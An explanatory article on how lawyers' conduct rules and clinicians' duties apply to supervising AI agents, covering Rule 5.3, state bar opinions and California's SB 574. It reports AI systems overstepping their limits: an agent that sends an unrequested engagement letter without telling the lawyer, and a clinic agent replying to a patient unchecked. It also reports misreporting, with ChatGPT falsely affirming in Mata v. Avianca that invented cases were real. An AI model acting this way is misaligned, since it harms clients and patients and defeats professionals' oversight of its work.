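# How professional duty rules apply to AI agents that act for lawyers and clinicians

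## What do lawyers and clinicians owe when someone else does the work?

Professional duty rules are the obligations that come with a licence to practise law or medicine. They require professionals to work competently, protect what clients and patients disclose, be loyal to them, and take responsibility for their helpers. Lawyers and clinicians have always used helpers, such as paralegals, secretaries, nurses, copying firms and answering services. Some now use AI agents, which are software that reads files, writes to clients and patients, and takes steps on its own. US regulators have mostly applied their existing rules to these agents.

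Under all of those rules, a professional who delegates work stays responsible for the duties that come with it. Lawyers call such duties non-delegable. The professional also takes on a further duty to choose, instruct and supervise the helper with reasonable care.

### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and can act without a prompt for each one, for example by sending a message or changing a record. A plain chatbot only answers questions, and a person takes any action that follows. In the banking example in Microsoft's *What is an AI agent?*, a chatbot tells a customer the balance, while an agent can also warn the customer about unusual spending and transfer money.

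NIST, the US federal standards agency, describes an agent in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) as at least one generative AI model, which produces text or other content, plus "scaffolding", software that gives the model tools. The two typically work in a loop. The model receives a goal and picks a tool, such as a mailbox search. The scaffolding runs the search and returns the result, which the model uses to pick its next step. The loop continues until the model treats the goal as met or some limit stops it. The same model can therefore be used in a chatbot or an agent, depending on the tools and permissions someone has given it.

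NIST confined its request to systems whose actions leave persistent changes outside the system, and excluded chatbots not set up to act autonomously. This distinction is useful for professionals too, because a bad draft harms no one until somebody relies on it, while a bad email sent by an agent has already gone out. Oregon State Bar's *Formal Opinion No 2026-208* (2026), which deals with agents that sign up new clients, also describes systems that create further agents without human input once they have an ultimate goal. A supervisor may therefore not know how many agents are at work.

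Product labels are little help here. CSIS, a Washington think tank, warns in *Lost in Definition* that "agentic AI" covers everything from basic chat assistants to complex autonomous workflows. A lawyer or clinician therefore has to ask what a given product can access and what it can do without a person's approval.

### Rules, opinions, statutes and orders

A statute is a law that a legislature passes. It binds everyone it describes, and is enforced by a prosecutor, an agency or an injured person, depending on the statute.

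A conduct rule is narrower because it binds only members of the profession. For lawyers, it usually comes from the state's highest court. The American Bar Association (ABA), a voluntary body, publishes a template called the Model Rules of Professional Conduct. The template has no force until a state adopts it, often with changes. For example, the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court adopted *Rules of Professional Conduct Rule 5.3* (2015) from the template in March 2015, and the rule took effect that July. A disciplinary office investigates complaints, and penalties range from a private reprimand to loss of the licence.

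In the Model Rules, "shall" marks a duty whose breach can bring discipline, while "may" leaves a choice to the lawyer, according to the rules' introduction, reprinted in the Association of Corporate Counsel's *Ethical Quandaries in Legal Practice* (2024). The comments printed under each rule add no obligations. Breaking a rule does not by itself give a client the right to sue, though the client can use the breach as evidence that the lawyer fell below the proper standard.

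An ethics opinion is a bar body's advisory reading of the conduct rules. It is persuasive but usually not binding. The Minnesota Lawyers Professional Responsibility Board, the state's disciplinary board, once warned lawyers that ignoring its opinions might bring discipline. In 2001 the state's highest court found in *In re Admonition Issued in Panel File No. 99-42* that this warning did not give lawyers definitive notice that the opinions were binding. The current wording of the board's *Lawyers Professional Responsibility Board Opinions* cites that case and describes the opinions as interpretations that guide lawyers without binding the court.

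Opinions still matter in practice, because following one is decent evidence that a lawyer acted reasonably, and a lawyer who ignores one will have to explain why. The ABA issued its national opinion on generative AI, Formal Opinion 512, on July 29, 2024. No state has to follow it, but Humiston (2024), writing from Minnesota's lawyer discipline office in *Ethics guidance for generative AI use*, recommended it to anyone with even a minor interest in the topic, and such endorsements give an advisory text much of its influence.

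California's state bar has issued guidance on generative AI and is separately considering rule changes. The state's Supreme Court asked the bar on August 22, 2025 to consider addressing agentic AI, according to a staff report, the State Bar of California's *Agenda Item 6.3*. The bar's ethics committee responded with its *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which interprets the existing rules. The guidance often uses the word "must", but its force comes from those rules. The committee is also considering amendments to the rules, which would themselves bind lawyers once adopted. Public comment on the amendments closed on May 4, 2026, according to Dent (2026), in *New guidance, proposed rule changes on generative AI in legal practice*.

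A court order works faster than any of these because it binds the people it covers as soon as the judge issues it, and the judge can punish disobedience directly, for instance with a fine. Some judges issue standing orders that apply to every case before them. The State Bar of California tells lawyers to check for rules and orders that require them to disclose AI use, because a filing that satisfies every conduct rule can still violate a judge's order.

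### The lawyers' rules in plain words

Rule 1.1, on competence, requires the knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation that the representation reasonably needs. In 2012 the ABA amended a comment to the rule to say that keeping up with legal practice includes the "benefits and risks associated with relevant technology". According to LawSites' *40 States, D.C. and P.R. Have Adopted the Duty of Technology Competence*, 42 jurisdictions have adopted this duty. Comments add no obligations, so strictly speaking the amendment only interprets the existing duty of competence.

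Rule 1.6, the confidentiality rule, forbids a lawyer to reveal "information relating to the representation of a client" without informed consent, unless the disclosure is impliedly authorised to carry out the work or falls within a listed exception, such as preventing reasonably certain death (American Bar Association, 2024). Informed consent means agreement after the lawyer has explained the material risks and the reasonable alternatives. The rule covers information from any source, including facts a lawyer finds in a public archive while working on the case. It is far wider than privilege, the rule of evidence that keeps certain lawyer-client communications out of court.

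The same rule requires lawyers to make reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorised access and accidental disclosure. A leak that happens despite such efforts is not a violation. What counts as reasonable depends on how sensitive the information is, how likely a leak is without more safeguards, what those safeguards would cost, and how much they would interfere with the work. Lawyers in a firm may ordinarily share client information with each other, unless the client has told the firm to restrict it to particular people.

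A conflict of interest is a competing duty or interest that threatens a professional's loyalty. Under Rule 1.7, a lawyer has a conflict if the work for one client is directly adverse to another current client, or if there is a significant risk that another duty or a personal interest will materially limit the work. A lawyer may not sue a current client without consent, even over an unrelated matter. Clients can consent to many conflicts, confirmed in writing, if the lawyer reasonably believes that competent and diligent work is still possible. Even with consent, a lawyer may not represent both sides of the same lawsuit. Firms must have reasonable procedures for finding conflicts. According to a comment to the rule, in the Association of Corporate Counsel reprint, not knowing about a conflict is no excuse if the firm never set up such procedures.

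Among other things, Rule 1.8 restricts business deals with clients and forbids using a client's information to that client's disadvantage. A lawyer who learns that a client plans to buy several parcels of land may not buy one of them in competition, even if the lawyer tells no one about the plan. Rule 1.9 extends the duty of loyalty to former clients. A lawyer may not represent someone against a former client in the same or a substantially related matter without the former client's written consent.

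Under Rule 1.10, one lawyer's conflict generally counts as a conflict for the whole firm, which is called imputation. One exception is that when a lawyer brings a conflict from a previous firm, the new firm can sometimes keep the case by screening the lawyer, which means keeping the lawyer and the lawyer's information away from the matter. The firm must set up the screen in time, give the screened lawyer no share of the fee from the case, and promptly notify the former client in writing. The conflict of a nonlawyer, such as a paralegal, does not spread to the firm, but the firm must ordinarily screen that person.

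Rule 1.18 also gives some protection to prospective clients, meaning anyone who consults a lawyer about possibly hiring that lawyer, even if they never become a client. The lawyer may not use or reveal what they disclose, however short the conversation. If the information could significantly harm the prospective client in the matter, the lawyer may not act for the other side, and neither may the firm without consent or a screen. A consultation can happen without a meeting. If a website invites people to submit details of their case without a clear warning that limits the lawyer's obligations, a consultation probably begins when someone responds.

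Two rules with almost the same structure govern supervision: Rule 5.1 covers other lawyers, and Rule 5.3 covers nonlawyer assistance, which is work done for a lawyer by someone without a law licence, inside or outside the firm. Under both, partners must make reasonable efforts to see that the firm has suitable policies and procedures, and a lawyer who directly supervises someone must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the person's conduct fits the lawyer's own obligations. Under the comments to Rule 5.3, lawyers should instruct assistants on ethics, particularly confidentiality, and their supervision should allow for the assistants' lack of legal training and the fact that they are not subject to professional discipline. For outside services, such as document management companies and online storage, the care required depends on the provider's experience and reputation, the nature of the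 service and the terms that protect client information.

Neither rule makes supervisors responsible for everything a helper does. A lawyer is responsible for a helper's misconduct if the lawyer orders it, knowingly ratifies it, or learns of it in time to limit the damage and does nothing. Otherwise, discipline requires some failing of the lawyer's own, such as careless supervision. Much therefore depends on what counts as reasonable effort and on whether the rule covers that kind of helper. According to NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026), the Oregon bar applies Rule 5.3 to the company that supplies an AI agent and does not treat the agent itself as an assistant.

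### Where the clinicians' duties are

Clinicians owe recognisably similar duties, but no single document contains them.

| Duty | Lawyers' rule | Clinicians' nearest counterpart | Who enforces the clinicians' version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competence | 1.1 | Licensing law; the standard of care | State licensing boards; courts in malpractice suits |
| Confidentiality | 1.6 | HIPAA and state privacy law | The federal health department; state authorities |
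| Loyalty | 1.7 to 1.10, 1.18 | Kickback and self-referral law | Federal prosecutors and the federal health department |
| Supervision | 5.1, 5.3 | Delegation rules in state medical and nursing law | Medical and nursing boards; courts |

Every state has a medical practice act, a statute that defines the practice of medicine and gives a medical board the power to enforce it. The Federation of State Medical Boards (2013) counted 70 such boards across the states and territories, because some states have a separate board for osteopathic physicians. According to the *Overview of State Medical Boards*, the boards license physicians, investigate complaints and discipline those who break the law. They are medicine's closest equivalent to lawyers' disciplinary offices, though they are state agencies that get their powers from legislatures.

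The standard of care is the care a reasonable professional would give in the same circumstances, and falling below it is negligence. Usually nobody writes the standard down in advance. In a malpractice suit, expert witnesses describe what competent colleagues would have done, and a judge or jury decides whether the defendant did it. A physician therefore cannot look up whether spending thirty seconds reading an agent's draft meets the standard.

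The two professions differ most in how they handle delegation. A physician can hand a nurse only work that state law allows nurses to do, and the nurse has a separate licence and answers to a separate board. Most medical assistants have no licence and work under the physician's authority. Nursing regulators teach a five-part check for delegating: the right task, in the right circumstances, to the right person, with the right instructions and the right supervision. A paralegal is in roughly the same position as a medical assistant, and so is an AI agent, since it has no licence that a board could take away.

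HIPAA, the health privacy law, binds most health care providers, health insurers and their contractors, and protects patient records in some of the ways Rule 1.6 protects client files. Kickback law matches the conflict rules much less closely. The federal Anti-Kickback Statute makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully give or take anything of value in return for referrals of business that federal health programmes pay for. A companion statute, usually called the Stark law, restricts physicians from referring Medicare patients for certain services to businesses in which they have a financial stake. Both statutes are about money, and neither has anything like imputation. Medicine has less need of it, because a hospital can treat both drivers from the same collision without harming either, while a law firm that represented both and sued one on behalf of the other would be betraying a client.

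### Why lawyers have one code and clinicians do not

Much of the explanation is who was in charge of the profession. According to the preamble to the Model Rules, ultimate authority over the legal profession lies largely with the courts because of the profession's closeness to government and law enforcement. Judges decide which lawyers may appear before them. So in most states a single body could adopt a complete code, and the ABA had one ready to copy. The Texas Center for Legal Ethics' *ABA Model Rules of Professional Conduct* dates the Canons of Professional Ethics to 1908, a Model Code to 1969 and the Model Rules to 1983. The Canons drew on an 1887 Alabama code, which borrowed from a judge's lectures of 1854.

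Medicine never had an equivalent of the state supreme court. Legislatures created the medical boards, and courts developed negligence law case by case. Congress came to regulate medicine largely because it began paying for care through Medicare, and the kickback statute protects that spending. HIPAA followed in 1996 and began as health insurance legislation. Pope's course materials on health law treat state licensing, Medicare certification, hospital accreditation and specialty board certification as separate systems. The American Medical Association publishes a code of ethics, but it doesn't license physicians, and its code legally binds them only in states that have adopted it.

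For lawyers, only the law of professional discipline is collected in one place. They also face malpractice suits and ordinary statutes, and the Model Rules acknowledge this wider body of law. Having the disciplinary rules together still helps when a new technology arrives. The State Bar of California could go through its rules in order and write down what each means for AI. A clinic that wants the same thing has to assemble it from several agencies and from court decisions about other people's mistakes.

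### A law firm's agent and a clinic's agent

Two hypothetical workplaces illustrate the duties. In the first, a law firm gives an agent access to its email, client files and calendars, and lets it send messages. The State Bar of California warns that a badly configured agent with this kind of access to a firm's internal systems may disclose information across matters. Suppose an opposing lawyer emails to ask for a new date for a witness interview. The agent reads the email, checks the calendar, finds the court's deadline in the case file, and replies with a date. If it misread the deadline, the firm has a competence problem. If the reply mentions that the client will be in hospital that week, it may breach confidentiality. The agent may also have read the files of every other client of the firm, including some whose interests conflict, and no lawyer reviewed the message before it was sent.

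The second workplace is a clinic. Its agent works as an "ambient scribe," listening to visits and drafting the clinical notes. It also answers patients' messages and queues prescription refills for a clinician to approve. A patient writes that her blood pressure tablets are running out and that she has felt dizzy lately. The agent sends a friendly reply about drinking more water and queues the refill, which a physician approves along with forty others. But dizziness can be a sign that the dose is too high. No one checked the reply, and the physician who approved the refill may never have seen her message.

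## Is an AI agent a tool, an assistant or a contractor under lawyers' rules?

The law firm's agent in the last example answered an opposing lawyer's email before any lawyer had read the reply. Which rule the firm may have broken depends partly on what the agent is. If it is a tool, like a word processor, Rule 1.1 requires the lawyer to use it competently. If it is an assistant, like a paralegal, Rule 5.3 requires a lawyer to supervise it. If it is a service from an outside contractor, Rule 5.3 still applies, but the lawyer supervises the company. US regulators have taken all three views, sometimes within one document. They all expect lawyers to monitor what AI does for them, so the classification mainly affects what a disciplinary body would have to prove.

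### Where regulators have put the agent

The State Bar of California treats an AI agent as a tool that lawyers must supervise. According to the first footnote of its 2026 guidance, the duty of competence requires lawyers to supervise "technological agents". The footnote gives "supervise" its ordinary meaning except where the text refers to the supervision rules themselves. Under those rules, 5.1 to 5.3, the guidance tells managing lawyers to write AI policies and train their staff, so the rules cover the people who use an agent rather than the agent itself.

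The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amended Rules of Professional Conduct* (2026) keeps this division. A new comment to Rule 1.1 would require lawyers to exercise professional judgment over "all aspects" of their use of technology. LawNext's *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026) describes the change to Rule 5.3 as adding AI to the scope of supervision, but the State Bar's own summary describes it as a change to the instruction lawyers give nonlawyer assistants. On that description, lawyers would have to instruct their staff about AI, but the rule would not treat AI itself as a nonlawyer assistant.

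*Good Help* (Fucile, 2024), a column in the Washington state bar's magazine, had earlier given lawyers similar advice. Fucile thought Rule 5.3 was clearly about human nonlawyers, and treated the use of "virtual" assistants as a matter of lawyers' duties of competence and confidentiality.

The District of Columbia has applied Rule 5.3 to people and to outside services. *Attorneys' Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Client Matters*, a D.C. Bar ethics opinion from April 2024, applies Rules 5.1 and 5.3 to lawyers' and nonlawyers' use of AI. On April 7, 2025, the D.C. Court of Appeals added two comments to Rule 5.3. They do not mention AI because the bar proposed them more than two years before ChatGPT was released. The D.C. Bar's *Court of Appeals Solicits Comment on Proposed Amendments to D.C. Rules* (2024) dates the proposal to April 2020.

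Miller, Grossman and colleagues (2025) explain in *HWG Ethics & Malpractice Group Client Alert* that one of the new comments resembles the ABA's comment on outside services such as online storage. The other covers cases where the client chooses the provider. Under the D.C. Bar's *Rule 5.3*, the lawyer should then ordinarily agree with the client on how to divide responsibility. This could matter soon, for instance if a corporate client insists that its law firm use the client's own AI agent.

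In Formal Opinion 512, the ABA also applied the supervision rules to people and companies, but it did not decide whether the AI itself counts as a nonlawyer. Managing lawyers must set clear policies on generative AI, and supervisors must make sure the firm's lawyers and nonlawyers are trained and meet their obligations when they use it. A lawyer who sends work to an outside provider must check that the provider is capable and will protect client information.

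Oregon's contractor view comes from the Oregon State Bar's Formal Opinion 2026-208, *Chatbots and AI Agent Communications* (2026). For "vendors of chatbot services", the bar suggests that lawyers check references and credentials, learn the vendor's security policies and hiring practices, and sign confidentiality agreements. The opinion isn't entirely consistent, because the bar later relies on Rule 5.3 to recommend that a lawyer approve an agent's autonomous actions, which amounts to supervising the agent itself, regardless of who sold it.

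Florida came closest to calling AI an assistant. According to CLEAR's *Florida considers guidance for lawyers' use of AI*, the Florida Bar's governors had asked whether lawyers must supervise generative AI under the standard for nonlawyer assistants. The bar's *Ethics Opinion 24-1* (2024) concedes that its rule defines an assistant as "a person", but finds that many of the standards for assistants "provide useful guidance". It then goes beyond guidance, stating that lawyers "must" have policies for generative AI like those for human assistants and "must" review its work in situations where they would review a paralegal's.

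Florida's concession about "a person" is weaker than it seems, because the paragraph that the opinion cites in the Florida Bar's *Rule 4-5.3* is about who may use the title of paralegal. The supervisory duties are in the next paragraph, which begins with "a nonlawyer employed or retained by or associated with a lawyer".

Some of the disagreement is over the title of Rule 5.3, which the ABA changed in 2012 from "Nonlawyer Assistants" to "Nonlawyer Assistance". Fucile reads this as confirming that the rule covers independent contractors as well as employees. Oregon made the same change in 2014 to recognize the "broad range of nonlawyer services" that lawyers use, according to a note in the Oregon State Bar's published rules. Meyers and Adler, the chairman and the AI governance director of the law firm Akerman, think the ABA partly anticipated today's agents, since its 2012 comments included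 services that rely on technology (*Who supervises the system?*, 2026).

Fucile is probably right about what the drafters meant. But the comment on online storage applies the rule to a largely automated service, as long as a company provides it. The text of Rule 5.3 therefore better supports treating an agent as a contractor than as an assistant.

### Rule 5.3, element by element

The rule applies only to nonlawyers who are employed by, retained by or associated with a lawyer. The Model Rules define neither "nonlawyer" nor "person". A software company that a firm pays easily counts as a nonlawyer the firm has retained. An AI agent is covered only if software can be "associated with" a lawyer, but the rule's later paragraphs all refer to the conduct of a "person".

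The American Bar Association's *Rule 5.3* then has three paragraphs, the last with two branches.

| Paragraph | Which lawyers | What a disciplinary body must show | Must the helper have done wrong? | Must the lawyer have known? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (a) | Partners and other managing lawyers | No reasonable efforts to give the firm measures that reasonably assure proper conduct | No | No |
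| (b) | The helper's direct supervisor | No reasonable efforts to ensure proper conduct | No | No |
| (c)(1) | Any lawyer | The lawyer ordered the conduct or ratified it | Yes | For ratification, yes |
| (c)(2) | Managing lawyers and direct supervisors | The lawyer knew while the consequences could still be avoided or mitigated, and took no reasonable remedial action | Yes | Yes |

Paragraph (a) is fairly easy to apply to agents. A firm's "measures" could include a list of its agents, limits on what each can open and send, a log that someone reads, and a way to stop an agent quickly. A firm with none of these could be in breach even if nothing had gone wrong.

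Paragraph (b) is harder to apply because an agent may not have an obvious supervisor, as a paralegal usually does. Suppose a partner buys the agent, the IT department sets its permissions, and a junior lawyer gives it a task. Each controls part of what the agent does, but the rule applies only to the lawyers.

Fucile illustrates paragraph (b) with a case about a human assistant, *Richards v. Jain* (2001). A federal court in Washington state disqualified a law firm from the case after its paralegal read 972 of the opposing side's privileged emails and moved them into the firm's case database. The court pointed to the failure of the firm's lawyers to tell the paralegal what to do on finding such messages. A lawyer would fail in the same way by giving an agent a folder that may hold privileged messages without instructing it to stop when it finds one.

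Paragraph (c) differs because it makes the lawyer responsible for the helper's act itself. It applies only if the lawyer had a part in the matter and the act would break the rules if a lawyer did it. The Oregon State Bar's opinion describes the lawyer as "generally responsible" for a nonlawyer's conduct, which is broader than the rule it interprets. Oregon's equivalent paragraph, (b), has the same limits as the ABA's (c), and the rule prevails over the opinion.

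The Arkansas Supreme Court's *In Re Amendments to the Arkansas Rules of Professional Conduct* (2025) proposed a new preamble paragraph under which "non-human assistance" would neither excuse nor mitigate a violation. This would remove a defence, but a disciplinary body would still first have to find a violation of another rule.

### When does a lawyer know in time?

Paragraph (c)(2) may seem never to apply to an agent that can write and send forty messages before anyone looks, because nobody would know of the messages in time to stop them.

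Paragraph (c)(2) can still apply after an agent has acted. It requires the lawyer to know of the conduct while its consequences can be avoided or mitigated, and those consequences often come well after the act. If an agent sends a letter at two in the morning and a lawyer reads the log at nine, the recipient has probably not relied on the letter yet. The lawyer then has to act, for example by calling the recipient. Even if a confidential document went to the wrong person, the lawyer can mitigate the harm by asking for it back. When (c)(2) doesn't apply, the reason is much more often that the lawyer hasn't read the log, and so doesn't know of the conduct, than that the agent acted too fast.

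"Knows" means actual knowledge, which a tribunal may infer from the circumstances. The D.C. Bar called this a high threshold when it discussed false statements to courts, and the same definition applies throughout its rules. A lawyer who knows that agents sometimes send odd letters does not necessarily know about a particular letter. A notification about that letter would be strong evidence of knowledge if the lawyer opened it, but weak evidence if the lawyer did not.

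This gives lawyers a bad incentive, because a lawyer who never reads the log is safer under (c)(2) than one who reads it and is slow to act. Paragraphs (a) and (b) remove most of the advantage of not looking. Fucile describes two Washington cases that show how these provisions apply together. In *In re VanDerbeek* (2004), a solo practitioner was disbarred after she learned that her office manager was systematically overbilling clients and did nothing to correct it. In *In re Trejo* (2008), an assistant used the firm's client trust account for a private cheque fraud. The lawyer did not know about the fraud but was still disciplined for failing to supervise. The state's Supreme Court found that he had "completely abdicated all responsibility" for trust accounting to the assistant. A lawyer who lets an agent run for months without looking at what it sends is in much the same position as Trejo.

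"Ordered" is also hard to apply because people give agents goals rather than specific instructions. A lawyer who types "sign up this caller as a client" has not asked the agent to send any particular letter. But if the lawyer also supplied a template letter and left the agent able to send it, a disciplinary body could reasonably argue that the lawyer ordered the result. The argument gets weaker the further the agent's method is from what the lawyer could have expected.

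### The engagement letter nobody requested

In an example from the Oregon State Bar, a lawyer gives an AI system the goal of engaging a person as a client. The system creates three agents, one to gather the person's information, one to draft an engagement letter and one to enter the details in the firm's records. Sending the letter would advance the goal, so an agent sends it without telling the lawyer. The recipient reasonably concludes that the firm has taken the case.

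In Oregon, whether someone is a client depends on whether they reasonably believe they are one. The Florida Bar describes a similar test, which applies whatever the lawyer intended. An engagement letter from the firm is very strong grounds for that belief, so the lawyer probably owes the recipient competence, diligence and communication. A recipient who was injured in a car crash and has three weeks left to sue might stop looking for a lawyer, then miss the deadline because nobody at the firm opened the file.

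Lawyers send engagement letters every day, and doing so is not misconduct, so paragraph (c) cannot apply to the letter alone. A disciplinary body would also need, for example, a false statement in the letter about the firm's services or a conflict with an existing client.

If the agent is a tool, the disciplinary body would start with the lawyer's duty of competence. Under the State Bar of California's guidance, a lawyer should understand when a system may act without prompting and what safeguards it needs. The body would have to show that the lawyer either switched on the agent without finding out that it could send letters, or knew it could and added no check. It would not need to identify a supervisor or prove that anyone knew of the letter. But a lawyer violates California's Rule 1.1 only by failing to act competently intentionally, recklessly, with gross negligence or repeatedly, so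 one careless setting may not be enough. If the agent sent forty unwanted letters in a night, that might count as repeated failure or as one failure with forty results, and the rule's wording doesn't settle which.

If the agent is an assistant, ordinary carelessness is enough for a violation, because the standard is reasonable effort. The Florida Bar lets nonlawyers conduct a first interview if they identify themselves as nonlawyers, ask only factual questions, and give no legal advice about the case or the representation agreement. A disciplinary body could ask whether the firm held its agent to those limits and whether anyone checked. It would then face the objection that software is not a "nonlawyer", and Florida's opinion, which is advisory, does not fully answer that objection.

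If the agent is a contractor's service, the legal basis is stronger, but the facts may not fit it. The body would have to show that the lawyer made no reasonable effort to choose and direct the vendor. But the vendor may have done nothing wrong, since it sold a product that signs up clients and the lawyer told the product to do that. Checking the vendor's references and hiring practices would not have stopped the letter. If the firm built the agent from a freely downloadable model, there may be no vendor to supervise.

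The body could also allege that the lawyer broke a rule "through the acts of another", which Oregon's Rule 8.4(a)(1) forbids. An Oregon State Bar article on nonlawyer staff quotes that rule beside Rule 5.3. Rule 8.4(a)(1) is also hard to apply to software, since "another" most naturally means another person. If an agent is only a tool, the body arguably doesn't need the phrase, because the letter is the lawyer's own, as if a mail-merge program had sent it. On that view, the tool label can be the harshest for the lawyer, because Rule 5.3(c) limits when a lawyer is responsible for an assistant's misconduct, and no such limit applies to the lawyer's own letter.

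On any reading, the most practical protection is one that the Oregon State Bar recommends. The system automatically notifies a responsible lawyer of each such exchange, and the lawyer or a trained staff member promptly checks whether someone has become a client. This is good evidence of reasonable effort. It also gives the lawyer the knowledge that paragraph (c)(2) requires, so a firm that sets up the notices should read them.

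### Do the rules assume a human helper?

Morris (2026), in a public comment on California's proposed amendments, argues that AI may change how lawyers work but does not change who is professionally responsible. On this view, the existing rules are enough because they have always governed the lawyer, and it matters little what kind of helper did the work.

The engagement letter mostly supports this. Under each label, a disciplinary body has some way to hold a lawyer responsible for starting the agent and never checking its work. The problems are also familiar. NWSidebar notes that the Oregon opinion addresses some of the same issues as ABA Formal Opinion 506, on human staff who take in new clients. As Fucile summarises that opinion, trained staff may collect information for conflict checks and answer general questions about fee agreements, while lawyers remain responsible for understanding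 a client's objectives and answering legal questions. A firm could give an agent the same limits almost word for word.

Meyers and Adler disagree, arguing that the profession built its supervision rules around people and "bounded tools", and that an agent is neither because it has "no license to lose or judgment to train". Put more fully, the argument is that the rules assume a helper whom a lawyer can train, question and dismiss.

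The argument that an AI agent differs from a human assistant because it has no licence is weak, since most paralegals have no licence either and the comments to Rule 5.3 already allow for that. The argument about dismissal is stronger but only partly right. A firm can switch off an agent faster than it can fire anyone, but it loses the deterrent effect of dismissal, because a paralegal who fears losing a job will be careful even when nobody is checking.

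Written instructions and permissions do roughly the job for an agent that training does for a paralegal. Permissions can be stricter than any control a firm has over a person. For example, an agent with no access to outgoing mail cannot send an engagement letter, which a paralegal could do despite being trained not to. But an agent's behaviour may not last the way a paralegal's training does, because it may change when the vendor updates the model, so the State Bar of California tells lawyers to reassess their systems periodically.

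The analogy to a human assistant fails worst when a lawyer questions the agent about its work. A supervisor who doubts a paralegal's work can ask about it and usually learn something from the answer. The D.C. Bar recounts that the lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case about a brief with invented precedents, asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that they were. Models have improved a great deal since then, but a lawyer still has to check an agent's account of its own work, and the log of what the agent opened and sent is better evidence.

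So the existing rules can mostly settle who is at fault, but they give a careful lawyer much less guidance on how to supervise something that works faster than anyone can read. Critics made a related complaint about the first draft of California's amendments, which would have required lawyers to independently review and verify any output used in representing a client. A strict reading of that requirement would take away the efficiency that makes agents worth using, according to the Daily Journal's *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI*. On June 12, 2026, the bar's committee approved revised amendments for a second round of comment (State Bar of California, *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The June wording about judgment over "all aspects" leaves lawyers more room to decide which outputs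 need a close look.

Other bodies want provisions written specifically for AI. A New York City Bar committee has called for a national AI framework within the Model Rules, according to Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*. The New York State Bar Association's House of Delegates approved *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on October 31. The document covers nonlawyers, vendors and automated systems in one guideline and agentic AI in another.

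The Florida Bar is drafting an opinion specifically on AI agents. Robert (2026), in *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines*, quotes the draft's example of a system that manages a lawyer's calendar and assigns separate agents to review emails, record meetings and notify the people invited. According to the draft, each of those tasks has its own risks. The bar's ethics review committee is due to vote on the draft in the second week of December 2026, and the governors would probably hold a final vote in the spring.

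## What must a lawyer check, and what may never be handed over?

The Florida draft also lists work that an AI agent should never do, such as taking depositions and negotiating claims. Other regulators have set mostly similar limits, but they differ much more over how closely a lawyer must check the work that an agent may do. California has the most detailed rules on checking, and they contain several standards.

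### Oversight that grows with autonomy

The State Bar of California's 2026 guidance splits competence with AI into two duties. Before using a system, a lawyer must have a reasonable understanding of what it can do, what data it uses and what its risks are. The lawyer must then use independent judgment to review, verify and correct its output. This means catching invented cases and also keeping control of strategy. An agent makes a small strategic choice even when it decides which of five legal issues to research first.

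The more autonomy a system has, the more oversight the lawyer must provide, though the guidance doesn't specify how much each level of autonomy requires. If the law firm's agent can only draft replies, a lawyer has to open each draft to send it, so the normal workflow includes a check. If the agent can also send replies, no one has to look at them, so the firm has to add a check, such as an approval prompt or a log that somebody reads every morning.

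Under the guidance, lawyers must not let an agent make substantive legal determinations, give legal advice, prepare and file pleadings, or otherwise represent a client "without meaningful lawyer supervision and review". The guidance doesn't define "meaningful". A lawyer who approves forty letters in two minutes has hardly exercised judgment about any of them, even though they could have stopped each one.

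The guidance is stricter about courts. A lawyer must review and approve every document before it goes to a court, and lawyers must not let AI systems "autonomously" file documents, communicate with the court or make representations for them. Because the guidance bars only autonomous filing, an agent can probably upload a brief after a lawyer has approved the final version, but it may not upload whatever is in a folder at a set time without that approval.

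Junior lawyers must refuse to use an agent in a way that breaks their own professional obligations, even if a supervisor tells them to. An associate who knows that the firm's agent sends legal advice that no lawyer has read is not excused just because a partner set it up.

### What SB 574 requires

California's legislature has since put some of these duties into a statute, SB 574. The governor signed it on September 30, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Many articles about it describe earlier drafts, which differ a lot from the signed law. The table compares the June 22 draft, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026) describes it, with the signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026).

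| Subject | June 22 draft | Signed text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lawyers who delegate to AI | No ban | May not delegate "the practice of law" |
| Citations in court papers | Lawyer must have "personally read and verified" each one | A responsible lawyer must have "personally verified" each one |
| Telling the court about AI use | No duty | Duty for all documents submitted |
| Biased or harmful AI content | Lawyer must take reasonable steps to remove it | No such duty |
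| Judges' use of AI | Judges must disclose it | The courts' rule-making council must revisit its standard |

Lawyers have a general duty to take "reasonable steps" to verify the accuracy of AI output and to correct errors in any material they use. What is reasonable can vary with the task, so this standard is looser than the State Bar's guidance, which at one point makes lawyers responsible for reviewing and approving "all outputs".

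The statute requires a lawyer responsible for submitting a court paper to have personally verified every citation in it, including those a human found. A check by a paralegal or a second agent is not enough.

Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances* (2026) describes two late changes to this clause. Legislators replaced "the attorney" with "an attorney", which seems to let an associate who shares responsibility for a brief check the citations for the partner. They also deleted "read and", so a lawyer may not have to read every cited case in full. But the statute doesn't define "verified", and a lawyer could confirm that a case exists and contains the quoted sentence yet miss that a later court overruled it. The safe course is to read enough to know that the case supports the point and is still good law.

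A court can sanction a lawyer for an unverified citation after giving notice and a chance to respond. The lawyer's firm is jointly responsible except in unusual circumstances, and the court may not fine a client who has a lawyer. The lawyer has 21 days to withdraw or correct the paper, and can often avoid a sanction under this section by doing so after an opponent finds an invented case. The section does not cover discovery, when the parties exchange evidence, so the personal verification rule seems not to apply to a discovery motion that cites an invented case. The duty to take reasonable steps still applies.

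The disclosure duty is broad and rather vague. Lawyers must tell the court about their use of generative AI "for all documents submitted to the court", but the statute sets no minimum amount of use and prescribes no wording for the disclosure. The State Bar notes that many legal research platforms already include some AI, so a lawyer may have to disclose even a single AI-assisted search. If nearly every filing carries a notice, judges will learn little from the notices.

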